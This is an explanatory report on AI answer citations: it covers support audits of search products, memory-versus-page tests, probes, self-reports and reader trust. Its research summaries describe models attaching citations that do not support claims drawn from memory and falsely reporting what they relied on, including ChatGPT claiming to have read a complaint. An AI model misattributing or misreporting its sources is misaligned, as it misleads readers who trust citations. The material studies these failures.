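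In *Large Libel Models?* (2023), the American law professor Eugene Volokh argued that a company might be negligent if it failed to take precautions such as checking its program's quotations against real text before showing them to users. A court could apply this idea under existing negligence law. The check tests whether the quoted words exist in a source, regardless of whether the model retrieved or remembered them. It would have caught the false quotations in *Farris*, but not the misstated holdings.

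## How often do cited pages support what AI answers say?

Volokh's precaution would catch made-up quotations. But most AI answers paraphrase, and checking a paraphrase requires a judgment about meaning. The checker splits the answer into claims, reads the page cited for each one, and decides whether the page supports the claim. Researchers have checked commercial products this way since 2023.

### Citation recall and citation precision

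In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) defined two scores. Citation recall is the share of an answer's claims that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim beside them. To judge a claim, the reader puts "according to the cited pages" in front of it and asks whether the result is true. A claim without a citation counts as unsupported even if it seems obvious, because it may not be to every reader.

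A citation that supports only part of a claim counts toward precision only when the cited pages together support the whole claim and no single page does. For example, if a sentence says that cycling helps the heart and lowers cholesterol, and one page reports the first benefit and another reports the second, both citations count.

The Tarnwick answer has four sentences and five citations, since the Hull sentence links to both pages. If each sentence is one claim, the scores are:

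citation recall = 2 supported sentences ÷ 4 sentences = 50%

citation precision = 2 supporting citations ÷ 5 citations = 40%

The cited pages support only the revenue figure and the founding date. The two pages cited for the Hull sentence don't support its causal claim, even when read together, so neither counts as a supporting citation.

A provider could easily inflate just one of these scores. If the assistant had cited the announcement only for the revenue and left the other three sentences uncited, its precision would have risen to 100% while its recall fell to 25%. An assistant that cited every page on the web for every sentence would have high recall and almost no precision.

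The scores also depend on choices unrelated to the answer. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation backed by the US standards institute NIST, in which partial support earns half a point and assessors judge only the first page cited for each sentence. The Tarnwick answer would get 2.5 points out of 4, or 63%, on both measures. Other researchers split sentences into single facts. The founding sentence then becomes three claims (who, where and when) and the Hull sentence two (the closure and its cause), and the answer scores 5 out of 7, or 71%. The one damaging falsehood in the answer has the same weight as the city in the founding sentence.

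### Can software do the reading?

Liu and colleagues paid people to read the pages, which took about four minutes per answer. Audits of tens of thousands of claims use software instead. One text entails another if a person who accepts the first should also accept the second. "Edith Marlow founded the company in Sheffield in 1962" entails "The company dates from the 1960s", but not the other way around. An entailment model receives the page's text and the claim, and outputs whether the page entails the claim. Some audits use small models trained for this task. In others, researchers give a general language model written instructions for judging support.

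Early attempts to use AI models to check whether sources support answers had mixed results. *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023) reports about 85% accuracy for GPT-4, but warns against over-optimism because the answers came from a Bing product that also ran on GPT-4. *AttributionBench* (2024) still describes the task as very challenging.

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison of AI and human judgments of support. Trained assessors and GPT-4o labeled the same 6,742 sentence-passage pairs as full, partial or no support. Their labels matched 56% of the time. GPT-4o was more lenient, finding no support in 1,211 pairs, compared with 2,338 for the assessors.

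The other 44% includes mistakes by the human assessors as well as by GPT-4o. Thakur and colleagues gave a sample of 537 disagreements to another person, who sided with GPT-4o about half the time and with the original assessor only about a third of the time. Some assessors had missed a statement in the middle of a passage, and others seem to have relied on what they already knew about the subject. Averages over many verdicts were much more reliable than individual verdicts, and GPT-4o and the assessors ranked the 45 competing systems in a similar order.

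Newer automated checkers agree with people more often, though the samples are small. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) reports 81% exact agreement on 200 statements. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) also found 81% agreement on 100 statements, using an open model called HallOumi. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) found agreement in 98 of 100 cases using a general model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning.

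Errors in a checker matter most when they lean one way. HallOumi, unlike GPT-4o, is too strict. In the 100 statements that Agnoli and colleagues checked by hand, people judged 67 supported, and HallOumi passed only 51 of those (76%). It wrongly passed 3 of the other 33 (9%). In the full audit it passed 47.1% of statements. If p is the true share, then

0.471 = 0.76p + 0.09(1 − p)

which gives p ≈ 0.57. The correction adds about ten percentage points. Because it rests on only 100 hand-checked statements, the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from 45% to 69%.

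### The first audit, and a study of news answers

Liu and colleagues tested Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat in early 2023. They used 1,450 questions, including old Google searches and essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam, and 34 trained annotators judged the answers. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences in the answers, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

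Results varied widely among the four products. YouChat's recall was 11%, because it often gave no citations, while Perplexity's was 69%. Bing Chat had the best precision, at almost 90%, but the lowest ratings for usefulness. It tended to copy or closely paraphrase its sources, so its citations were accurate but its responses did not always answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied sentences about biological evolution. Across the four products, higher precision was associated with lower perceived usefulness. Four products are too few to establish a general rule, but the Bing example shows how a provider could improve its citation score without helping the reader.

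In a 2025 study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU, 2025) reports at least one significant problem in 45% of responses. Sourcing was the most common cause, affecting 31% of responses. Gemini had a significant sourcing problem in 72% of its responses, and each of the other assistants in fewer than 25%. Major accuracy issues, such as invented details or outdated information, affected 20% of all responses.

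These percentages describe whole responses, so they aren't comparable to a citation recall of 51.5%. A single bad attribution puts even a long response in the 31%. The sourcing category also covers more than whether citations support the answer, since it includes answers that credit a broadcaster with a false claim it never made. The gap between Gemini and its rivals is more informative, because the journalists held all four assistants to the same standard. According to the security association ASIS International, the share of answers with significant issues on questions about BBC news fell from 51% in an earlier BBC study to 37%.

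### What the 56% figure measures

The best-known recent figure comes from Oumi, a startup that sells tools for building AI models, which tested Google's AI Overviews at the request of The New York Times. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that Oumi analyzed 4,326 searches and found that the overviews answered correctly 85% of the time with the Gemini 2 model and 91% after the switch to Gemini 3, while the share of correct answers that were "ungrounded" rose from 37% to 56%. The Times article, as quoted in beSpacific's *How Accurate Are Google’s A.I. Overviews?*, defines ungrounded answers as those whose linked websites "did not completely support the information they provided".

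Oumi gives nearly the same numbers in its own account. About 91% of the Gemini 3 overviews were correct, and 39% were both correct and fully supported, so roughly 57% of the correct ones lacked full support. The method described in the account makes that figure less dramatic than it sounds.

The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of more than 4,000 difficult factual questions that OpenAI wrote to test language models. One AI model judged whether each overview answered the question correctly. Another, an unreleased version of HallOumi, judged whether the sources supported each claim. An overview counted as fully supported only if its sources supported every claim in it, including claims that went beyond the question. Suppose someone had asked when Tarnwick Valves was founded, and the overview had answered "1962", linked to the announcement, and added the sentence about Navy pumps. Oumi would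 have counted the answer as correct but not fully supported. So the 56% doesn't mean that more than half of the correct answers had no source for the answer itself.

Oumi also checked the overviews against only the linked passages, rather than whole pages. Google's links often lead to a particular passage, and Oumi used only overviews whose links all did. A claim could therefore fail even if the same page confirmed it elsewhere. Oumi acknowledges that Google's model may have used other text on the pages, or sources that users never see.

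Google replied that the study had "serious holes". According to Oumi, a Google spokesperson objected that SimpleQA doesn't resemble real searches and has errors in its answer key. Google prefers its own fact-checked version of SimpleQA, which has about a quarter of the questions. Oumi answered that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by no more than about 3%. Errors in the key mainly affect the 91% accuracy figure, because whether a passage supports a sentence doesn't depend on the key. Google's objection about real searches is stronger, because SimpleQA's questions are deliberately hard. Another weakness is that Oumi reports hand-checking its support judge on only 25 overviews, all of them accurate.

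### Three audits of one product

Oumi found that the sources supported 67% of individual claims. Two other audits of AI Overviews in 2026 produced quite different figures.

| | Oumi | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Early 2026 | March–April 2026 | September 2026 |
| Questions | Hard factual questions | Trending searches, many about sports | Health questions |
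| Text the checker read | The linked passages | Full text of the pages cited in the overview | Pages cited for the statement |
| Claims supported | 67% | 89% | 57% after correction |

Xu and colleagues entered 55,393 trending searches, received 7,583 AI overviews, and split them into 98,020 claims. The cited pages contained no support for 7.0% of the claims, contradicted 2.7%, and contradicted each other on 1.4%. In one case, an overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, but a cited page explained that the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

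The cited pages supported every claim in about 42% of the overviews. If unsupported claims were scattered at random, an overview with 13 claims, roughly the average, would have about a one-in-five chance of containing no unsupported claims. Unsupported claims probably cluster, so some overviews are far worse than the average suggests. In 205 overviews, the cited pages supported fewer than half the claims.

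The 11% is probably too high as an estimate of Google's errors. Xu and colleagues couldn't read social media and video pages, and if those pages supported every failed claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5%. Weather pages had also changed by the time the researchers saved them, so correct forecasts looked unsupported. But their test was lenient in that it passed a claim if any page cited anywhere in the overview supported it, even if the page linked beside the claim didn't.

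Agnoli and colleagues used 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a collection of realistic health conversations with grading criteria written by doctors. One parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview included advice to keep the child awake, which was not in any of the cited pages. The 57% figure covers only statements that had a citation and whose cited pages could be read. A further 21% of all statements were factual claims with no citation. Counting those as unsupported, as Liu and colleagues would, lowers recall to about 40%.

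Xu and colleagues, by contrast, found support for 95% of claims about health, their best category, but they checked only 74 health overviews, all on trending subjects. The HealthBench questions averaged 44 words, and many described a patient's situation in detail. Agnoli and colleagues got broadly similar results when they kept only the shorter questions, so length doesn't fully explain the gap. The two studies also used different checkers, and Google may have changed the product between April and September. Nobody has run both methods on the same overviews, so we can't tell how much of the gap each difference explains.

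### Research agents

A research agent runs many searches and writes a long report with citations. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) built such agents from 14 language models and gave them 130 research questions. The study tested whether each cited link worked, whether the page was on topic, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence citing it.

For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the linked pages were relevant. But the pages supported the facts they were cited for in only 39% to 77% of cases, depending on the model. A reader who clicked on a few links to see whether they looked right would usually find nothing wrong.

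Allowing more searching made the citations less accurate. When Onweller and colleagues limited OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to two tool calls (actions such as running a search or opening a page), 79% of its citations passed the fact test, compared with 17% when it could make up to 150. Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate fell from 80% to 58%. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic. They suspect that the models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources.

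The scoring rules may partly explain the low scores. The software applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences that the model may not have based on any source. The AI judge also counted uncertain cases as failures. Other tests have produced higher scores. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. It also cites a 2026 test, based on real requests to Perplexity, in which the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. The Stanford team's findings on legal research tools fit the same pattern, in which the links work but the linked documents don't support the claims beside them.

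### What a law could do with these measurements

An AI answer can be accurate even when its citations don't support it. Between Oumi's two tests, Google's overviews became more accurate while their sources supported them less often. In the health audit, the share of supported statements in an overview had almost no relation to its accuracy and completeness by the doctors' criteria, and overviews with no citations scored about as well as the others. A rule requiring citations that support the answer would therefore not necessarily make answers more accurate, but it would let readers check them. This would help most when readers have no other way to find out whether a claim is true.

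Agnoli and colleagues suggest that the overviews may rely more on the model's memory than on retrieved pages, or that the system may write the answer first and then look for pages that agree with it. They couldn't test either idea, because a page can support a claim without being its source.

Outsiders can measure whether cited pages support an answer, which is the main advantage of using support as a legal standard. None of these audits needed Google's logs or a look inside its model. The CMA dropped its proposal for factuality metrics partly because figures from Google alone would be hard to compare with its rivals' performance. An independent auditor can avoid that problem by asking every product the same questions, as Liu and colleagues did with four search engines.

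Providers can still make citations difficult to check. Oumi and Xu and colleagues both disguised their software as an ordinary browser to get past Google's defenses against automated traffic. Cited pages also disappear behind paywalls or change after the answer appears. Xu and colleagues say their 40-day snapshot took substantial engineering effort, and they ask for official access for auditors. A copy of each cited page, saved when the answer appeared, would remove much of the doubt about their weather results.

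A law that set a minimum score would also have to specify what counts as a claim, which text the checker reads, how to treat claims without citations, and how often people must verify the checker's results. Otherwise, each provider could choose the method that suited it. If the law required pages to support 80% of claims, for example, AI Overviews would pass under the method of Xu and colleagues and fail under the other two. A serious error, such as the false sentence about Tarnwick's Hull plant, would also barely change an average score.

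A dispute over a single statement doesn't require any of these methods. A checker whose results differ from human judgments on one statement in five can help estimate a rate, but it shouldn't be used to decide whether a particular company was defamed. The Munich judges read the linked pages and found that they didn't contain the accusations.

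## Can anyone tell whether a claim came from the page or from memory?

The Munich judges could check whether the linked pages supported Google's overview by comparing the two. That comparison can't show whether a claim came from the pages or from the model's memory, because the finished text doesn't record how the model used the pages. To find out, researchers have edited the pages and asked the same question again, examined the numbers inside the model, and asked the model where the claim came from.

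### Changing a date and asking again

Abbas and colleagues ran their test of origin, which they call counterfactual value substitution, on six open models. One of their questions was when the Seljuk Empire began and ended. For that question, the test went like this:

1. The system retrieves five passages, and the model answers with citations. It gives 1037 as the year the empire began.
2. Software looks for a number that appears in both the answer and the passages, here 1037. It skips any number that is also in the question, because the model could copy it from there.
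3. The software replaces 1037 with a false date, 1866, everywhere in the passages and their titles.
4. The model receives the same question with the edited passages.
5. The software checks which of the two dates the new answer gives.

The model again answered 1037 and cited two of the edited passages, although that date was no longer in its input. The test therefore classed the claim as remembered. When the software moved the first iPhone's release to 1967, the model wrote that Apple released it on June 29, 1967. That answer is absurd, but it shows that the year came from the page.

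An early version of the test edited the body of each passage but not its title, so a model could still read the true year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics". The test then wrongly counted the year as remembered. After Abbas and colleagues fixed this, the share of one model's claims counted as remembered fell from 18.7% to 8.2%.

### How many claims came from memory

Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims came from memory, depending on the model. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

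| Model | Claims from memory | Remembered claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% (6 of 498) | 1 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% (27 of 417) | 12 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% (38 of 456) | 36 of 38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% (35 of 426) | 35 of 35 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% (56 of 420) | 50 of 56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% (70 of 446) | 66 of 70 |

The four largest models attached citations to 89% to 100% of the claims they drew from memory, about the same share as for claims they drew from the passages. Readers could therefore tell almost nothing about where a claim came from by whether it had a citation.

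Larger Qwen models relied on memory more often, but Llama-3.1-8B relied on it more often than a Qwen model nearly twice its size. Fouilhé and colleagues also found that larger models generally used memory more, though the 31 open models they tested differed widely by family. They found that rewording the question could shift a model's reliance on memory by 80 percentage points or more. In the test by Abbas and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B's reliance on memory rose from 5.4% to 12.6% when the prompt included four sample answers instead of none. A provider therefore couldn't measure this rate once and quote it for every product built on the same model.

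The share of claims counted as remembered also depended on the size of the edit. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6% when the false date was two to five years from the true one and 16.3% when the gap was 120 to 200 years. A model that rejects an impossible date may still have taken the true date from the page the first time, so the figures for small edits are probably the better guide.

The test can also fail to detect the use of memory. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value without any passages for 220 of its claims, but it followed the edited passage for 191 of them. In the original answers, those 191 values could have come from either the passage or memory.

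About a quarter of Qwen2.5-14B's records included an objection to information on the page. Asked when the last season of the television show *Jersey Shore* aired, the model gave the planted year, 2029, but added that the dates seemed "unusually high" and might be an error. Abbas and colleagues counted these claims as coming from the page because the answer used the page's date. Three volunteers who judged a sample of 120 items often disagreed. Their majority verdict matched the software's 83% of the time, and in 18 of the 20 mismatches they chose memory where the software had chosen the page.

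These results cover a narrow range of claims and models. The method works only on claims that contain a number, usually a date, so it can't be used to check who founded Tarnwick or why the Hull plant closed. About 70% of answers to the main set of short factual questions contained a usable number, compared with 17% of long explanations and 22% of lists. Between 19% and 24% of the records contained neither the true nor the false value and were excluded. None of the models had more than 14 billion parameters, and none was a closed commercial model. However, the editing test needs only the text of two answers, so a provider that controlled the retrieved pages could run it on a closed model.

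### Citations added to fit the answer

Wallat and colleagues reported a much higher figure, that up to 57% of citations were post-rationalised. They tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. The model first predicts which documents are relevant and which to cite, then writes the answer once without citations and once with them.

The researchers took a short cited phrase from an answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different document, where it did not support the claim, and asked the question again. Command R+ cited the altered document for that phrase in 12% of cases when the document was chosen at random, 57% when the model had previously marked it as relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

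The 57% is how often the trap worked, not the share of ordinary citations that are post-rationalised. It also doesn't show that the answer came from memory, because the model could have taken the fact from the original document and then mistakenly cited another one containing the same words. Abbas and colleagues test whether a model produced an answer without the page, whereas Wallat and colleagues test whether it attached a citation without good reason, so their percentages measure different things.

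van Dort and Heuss found a mechanism inside Llama-3.1-8B that could produce such careless citations. They gave the model a question, such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", once with a document that answered it and once with an unrelated document. They then copied some of the model's internal values from one run into the other. Changing the values at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or remove the citation, even though the question itself was identical. The values at the answer, "Kampala", mattered less. The model seems to cite partly because the subject of the question also appears in the document, which is a poor test of whether the document supplied the answer.

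They could also control the citations directly. Strengthening the components involved in citing by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations and barely affected the answers. A provider could use this method to make a model cite more consistently, but the extra citations wouldn't change where the answers came from.

### Why support checkers missed the edited dates

Running every question twice takes a lot of computation, so Abbas and colleagues looked for a way to detect remembered claims without generating a second answer. They first tried an entailment model, which audits use to judge whether a passage supports a claim. If the passages gave remembered claims less support, low scores would identify them.

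They didn't. The checker's AUROC averaged 0.51 across the six models, where 0.5 is chance. Three other entailment models did little better.

Abbas and colleagues argue that support checking can't work here because a model that answers from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer, so the citation passes the check. This reasoning is sound for ordinary answers, such as the one that gave Tarnwick's founding date.

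It doesn't explain the experiment's result, though, because the software had removed the true date from every passage, so no passage could agree with a remembered date. For Qwen2.5-7B, the cited passages contained the claimed value for none of the 35 remembered claims and for 96.5% of the cited claims that came from the passages. A checker that compared the numbers would have separated the two groups almost perfectly, but the entailment model gave the remembered claims a higher average support score (0.329) than the claims from the passages (0.214).

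Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that the checker failed to detect a contradiction in the passage it was given. Elsewhere they say the checker passes a claim because the passage is about the same subject, which fits the evidence better. Its low average on claims that really were in the passages also suggests that it was poorly suited to the task. The experiment is good evidence that these four entailment models fail to detect changed dates. A better checker might do well on the edited passages, but it would still fail on ordinary answers where page and memory agree.

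### Removing sentences, and removing the pages

Another approach is to remove parts of the pages and see whether the model would still make the claim. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) splits the retrieved text into sentences, removes a random selection of them, and measures how likely the model is to write the original claim from what remains. It repeats this with other random selections, then uses a simple statistical model to give each sentence a weight, which is high if removing that sentence makes the claim much less likely. In one example, 32 rounds were enough to trace a statement about Antarctic weather to two of the 98 sentences in the text.

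ContextCite can trace a mistaken claim to the passages that led to it, whereas a support checker would only reject the claim. For the sentence about the Hull plant, it might point to the closure announcement and the inspection report, even though neither page says one event caused the other. An editor could then see which two facts the model had wrongly linked.

In principle, a remembered claim should get no high weights, because it doesn't depend on any sentence. But when Abbas and colleagues ran ContextCite on Qwen2.5-7B's claims, it scored 0.507, no better than chance. They tested only one model, with few remembered claims, so the true score could plausibly be anywhere from 0.41 to 0.61. They suggest that removing a page tests whether the model needs it, not whether the model used it. If two pages both give Tarnwick's founding date, removing one changes little, even if the model took the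 date from that page. The model may also fall back on memory when a page is missing, even if it used the page when it was there.

Of the signals tested, the best came from removing all the pages at once. The detector compares the model's predictions with and without the pages at the exact point in the answer where the disputed number appears. If the model already gave 1962 a high probability without the pages, the date is more likely to have come from memory. Two versions of this comparison averaged 0.79, which means that, given one remembered claim and one claim from a page, such a detector would rank the remembered one as more suspicious about 79% of the time.

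That score depends on knowing which number to examine. In real use, nobody would have marked the founding date as doubtful, so the detector would have to check every number in the answer. Checking every number lowered its score on Qwen2.5-7B from 0.76 to 0.67.

The signal also measures whether the model could have remembered a fact, not whether it did. Among the 220 claims that Qwen2.5-7B could produce without the passages, only 29 counted as remembered in the editing test. Within that group, the detector scored 0.65. Abbas and colleagues say the open problem is separating what a model knew from what it used.

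### What happens with 1,000 claims

Even a fairly good detector gives many false alarms when what it looks for is uncommon. Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 cited claims and 82 of them come from memory, the rate measured for Qwen2.5-7B. Suppose also that a detector catches 60% of the remembered claims and wrongly flags 20% of the others, which is roughly what one would expect with an AUROC a little under 0.8.

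| | From memory | From a page | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 49 | 184 | 233 |
| Not flagged | 33 | 734 | 767 |
| Total | 82 | 918 | 1,000 |

Only 49 of the 233 flags (21%) are right. The provider would label 783 claims correctly if it followed the detector, but 918 if it ignored the detector and marked every claim "from a page".

Accuracy isn't the only consideration, because missing a remembered claim may do more harm than a false flag. Abbas and colleagues give a rule for deciding when flagging is worthwhile. Let p be the share of flags that are right (the detector's precision), and let c be the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false flag. Each correct flag avoids a cost of c, and each false flag adds a cost of 1, so the average gain per flag is

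pc − (1 − p) = p(1 + c) − 1.

This is positive only if

p > 1 / (1 + c).

If the two errors are equally harmful, c is 1, and more than half of the flags must be right for the detector to be worth using. If a miss is three times as harmful as a false flag, more than a quarter must be right. The illustrative detector's flags are right 21% of the time, so it is worth using only if a miss is at least 3.7 times as harmful as a false flag.

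The real detectors' precision never rose above 45% on any of the six models, even when they flagged only the most suspicious claims. When a miss counted three times as much as a false flag, flagging reduced the total weighted error by 32% for Qwen2.5-14B and by less than 8% for each of the other five.

The right value of c depends on what the reader wants to know, so the same detector could be worthwhile for one reader and useless for another. If a nurse only needs to know whether a page confirms a dose, failing to detect that the model remembered the dose matters very little, provided the page does confirm it. A miss is more serious for a company that has corrected its own history and wants to know whether AI answers will reflect the correction.

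Reducing false flags would help most. If the detector still caught 60% of remembered claims but wrongly flagged only 2% of the others, it would raise about 68 flags, 73% of them correct.

### Reading the model's internal states

The strongest results come from researchers who examine hidden states, the numbers a model computes in each layer as it processes text. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) created thousands of cases in which a model could get the answer only from a passage or only from memory. They removed a name from the passage if the model could already recall it, and left it in otherwise. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to distinguish the two kinds of case using the hidden states.

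The probes scored up to 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They also transferred well to two existing sets of questions, where 92% to more than 99% of their verdicts were correct. Abbas and colleagues got much worse results with their detectors, finding no useful signal once the passages were in the input. But they tested only the model's predictions for the next word, not its hidden states, which may contain information that those predictions don't reveal.

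The probes did worse on harder cases. When the passage contradicted the model's memory, they scored 0.77 to 0.81. In another test, Brink and colleagues put the correct answer word for word into an unrelated passage, and the score fell to 0.72. The probes may therefore be partly detecting that the answer appears somewhere in the input. Classifiers given only the text of the passages scored 0.65 to 0.67, so differences in wording may also have helped the probes.

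The case where both the passage and the model's memory could supply the answer is the most common in ordinary use and the hardest to test. A probe attributed 87% of answers in this case to the passage, but the researchers had no independent way to check those attributions, because they could be sure of an answer's source only when they had removed the alternative. They worked with three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and each model needs its own probe.

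A probe can also predict a model's behavior without identifying its cause. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) warns that an internal signal may predict which source a model follows, and that editing the signal may change the answer, even though the unedited model doesn't use that signal to choose. A probe's correct prediction would still be useful evidence of where a claim came from, but it wouldn't explain how the model produced the answer.

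In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) study the related question of whether the model saw the retrieved document during training. They run the model with and without the document and measure how much its hidden states change. A classifier then uses the changes in several layers to label each document as seen or unseen. On Wikipedia passages, its AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95 across nine models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. Methods that used only the model's word probabilities for the document scored 0.55 to 0.60.

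A model that saw a document in training may still have taken a fact from the copy in its input. It may also answer from memory when the document is new to it. For example, Tarnwick's announcement could be too recent to be in the training data, but the model could have already learned the founding date from an older article. The method would correctly class the announcement as unseen, even though the date came from memory. Yu and colleagues write that their method can't certify which source an individual answer used.

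There is also some doubt about what the method detects. In the Wikipedia test, the seen passages dated from before March 2017 and the unseen ones from after February 2018, so the classifier might partly be detecting how recent a text is. Matching the passages by topic gave similar scores but didn't remove the difference in dates. On another benchmark, the method performed at chance. The researchers blame a difference in where that benchmark's seen and unseen documents came from, but such a difference would normally make the two groups easier to tell apart.

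All of these methods need access to the model's internal numbers, so outsiders can't use them on a closed model without the provider's help. Yu and colleagues built a prototype auditing service that averaged about a quarter of a second per check, so speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle for a provider.

### Asking the model where its answer came from

It would be much simpler if assistants could reliably report their own sources. ChatGPT's false claim to have read the complaint about Mark Walters is one reason to doubt that they can, and they also do poorly in more systematic tests.

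In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested eleven leading models on questions that included a user's suggested answer. They told each model to end its answer by naming any information it had relied on. To find out whether the suggestion had mattered, they removed it and asked the question four more times. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had originally given the suggested answer but gave it at most once in the four repeats.

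Nine of the eleven models disclosed an influential suggestion in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 55% of cases, but it also credited 23% of the suggestions that had made no difference. GPT-5 mini credited nearly every suggestion, influential or not. The researchers scored each model by averaging how often it credited influential suggestions and how often it left out the others. Guessing would score 0.50, and the eleven models scored between 0.50 and 0.66.

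Models may report their use of retrieved pages more or less accurately than their use of users' suggestions. The researchers tested retrieved passages only on smaller open models. To improve these models' reports, they trained each one on its own answers, after correcting the last line of each answer using the results of the removal test. Scores on user suggestions rose to between 0.85 and 0.90 for four models. On passages that other researchers had written to argue for wrong answers, one model's score rose from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84.

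This is encouraging because it suggests that the poor results partly reflect how developers train their models. But errors remained common, and one trained model was wrong about one time in six across different kinds of information. When two pieces of information in the input pointed to different answers, the trained models scored only 0.75 to 0.82. Zhou and colleagues warn that users might take a model's statement that it relied on nothing as proof that the answer came from its own knowledge. For high-stakes settings, they recommend checks such as rerunning the question.

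They also found that training a model to admit an influence in its reasoning didn't carry over to its final answer. One such model scored 0.74 in its reasoning and 0.50 in its answer. An auditor who can read the reasoning could therefore get a better account of an answer's source than the user who sees only the answer.

Self-reports do seem to reflect something that happened while the model was answering. In *Context or Knowledge* (2026), Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues asked four open models whether an answer had come from a supplied document or from their own knowledge. As a model processes text, it stores intermediate results for each word. After the model had answered, the researchers replaced the document's stored results with those of a different document. The report never changed, so the model wasn't just checking its answer against the stored document.

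Next, they replaced the stored results for the question and answer with those from another run that had the same question and answer but a different document. Every report then matched the other run. For example, a model that had answered "Paris" when given an irrelevant document now attributed the answer to that document, because the replacement results came from a run whose document did give Paris as the capital.

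But these reports may describe which sources were available rather than which one the model used. When the document said that Paris was the capital of France, the models attributed their answer to the document, although they could also have answered from memory. Afendulev and colleagues don't claim that the reports were accurate, and they kept only the runs in which the model had first given the report they expected. Their experiment therefore explains how models produce these reports but doesn't measure how often the reports are accurate.

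*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) measured accuracy on a different task, in which models had to identify whether they had read an item earlier or produced it themselves. In the second experiment, which put more load on their memory of the conversation, they correctly identified 66% of the items they had read and 48% of those they had produced. Self-reports may therefore be less reliable in a long conversation than immediately after a short answer.

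### Tracing memory back to training documents

Even if a detector established that the sentence about the Navy pumps came from memory, a reader might still want to know which document the model had learned it from. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, searches the training data of the institute's open models for long word-for-word matches with an answer. This is possible because the institute publishes that data, which most large developers don't. If the old trade magazine were in the data and the model had repeated its wording, OLMoTrace could display the article. A match wouldn't prove that the model learned the claim from that article, because the same words may appear in many documents. If the model had paraphrased the article, the search might find no match.

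Influence functions address cause more directly by estimating how the probability of a sentence would change if one training document had counted slightly more during training. The calculation requires the model's parameters, the training documents and a lot of computing, and researchers have to use approximations for large models. A model may also have learned a well-known fact from thousands of documents, each with little influence. A less ambitious test, in *LUMOS* (2026), uses a probe to see whether a model's hidden states distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. This could indicate that the model had retained the fact about the Navy pumps, but not that it had learned the fact from the trade magazine.

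## How do source links and warnings change what readers believe?

Even an accurate source disclosure would mislead readers who misunderstood it. Courts have had to make assumptions about how readers respond. The Georgia judge gave weight to OpenAI's warnings, while the Munich judges thought users ordinarily had no reason to check Google's links. Researchers have tested how links and warnings affect readers.

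### Links make answers look more trustworthy

In the largest experiment, *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), 4,927 American adults saw Google's AI answers to nine searches on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. They rated each answer from 1 to 7 on accuracy, bias, completeness and other qualities, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a trust score. Everyone saw the same text, but some randomly chosen groups also saw extra features, such as reference links.

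Links raised trust by 0.09 points and willingness to share the answer with a friend by 0.12, both small effects. When Li and Aral randomly reshuffled the groups 500 times, a difference in trust that large appeared in about 3% of the shuffles, so the effect on trust is probably real.

In some answers, the researchers replaced one link with a broken or irrelevant one. Trust fell by only 0.02 points, which could easily be chance. They conclude that links raise trust even when the links are hallucinated or invalid. But they left any other links in those answers in place, so the result mainly shows that readers don't react to a single bad link.

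*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 303 people asked ChatGPT ten questions each and rated their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. Answers without citations averaged 7.73, those with one citation 8.10, and those with five 8.17. Some participants saw random citations, which were links taken from other people's questions. After adjusting for participants' backgrounds, the study found that valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by about 0.13. The 0.13 increase is small enough to be chance, so the evidence that random citations raise trust is much weaker than the evidence that citations in general do.

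In this experiment, ChatGPT wrote each answer first, and the researchers' software then searched Google for pages that matched it, so even the valid citations played no part in producing the answers. The links still raised trust, which suggests that citations chosen to fit an existing answer can also reassure readers.

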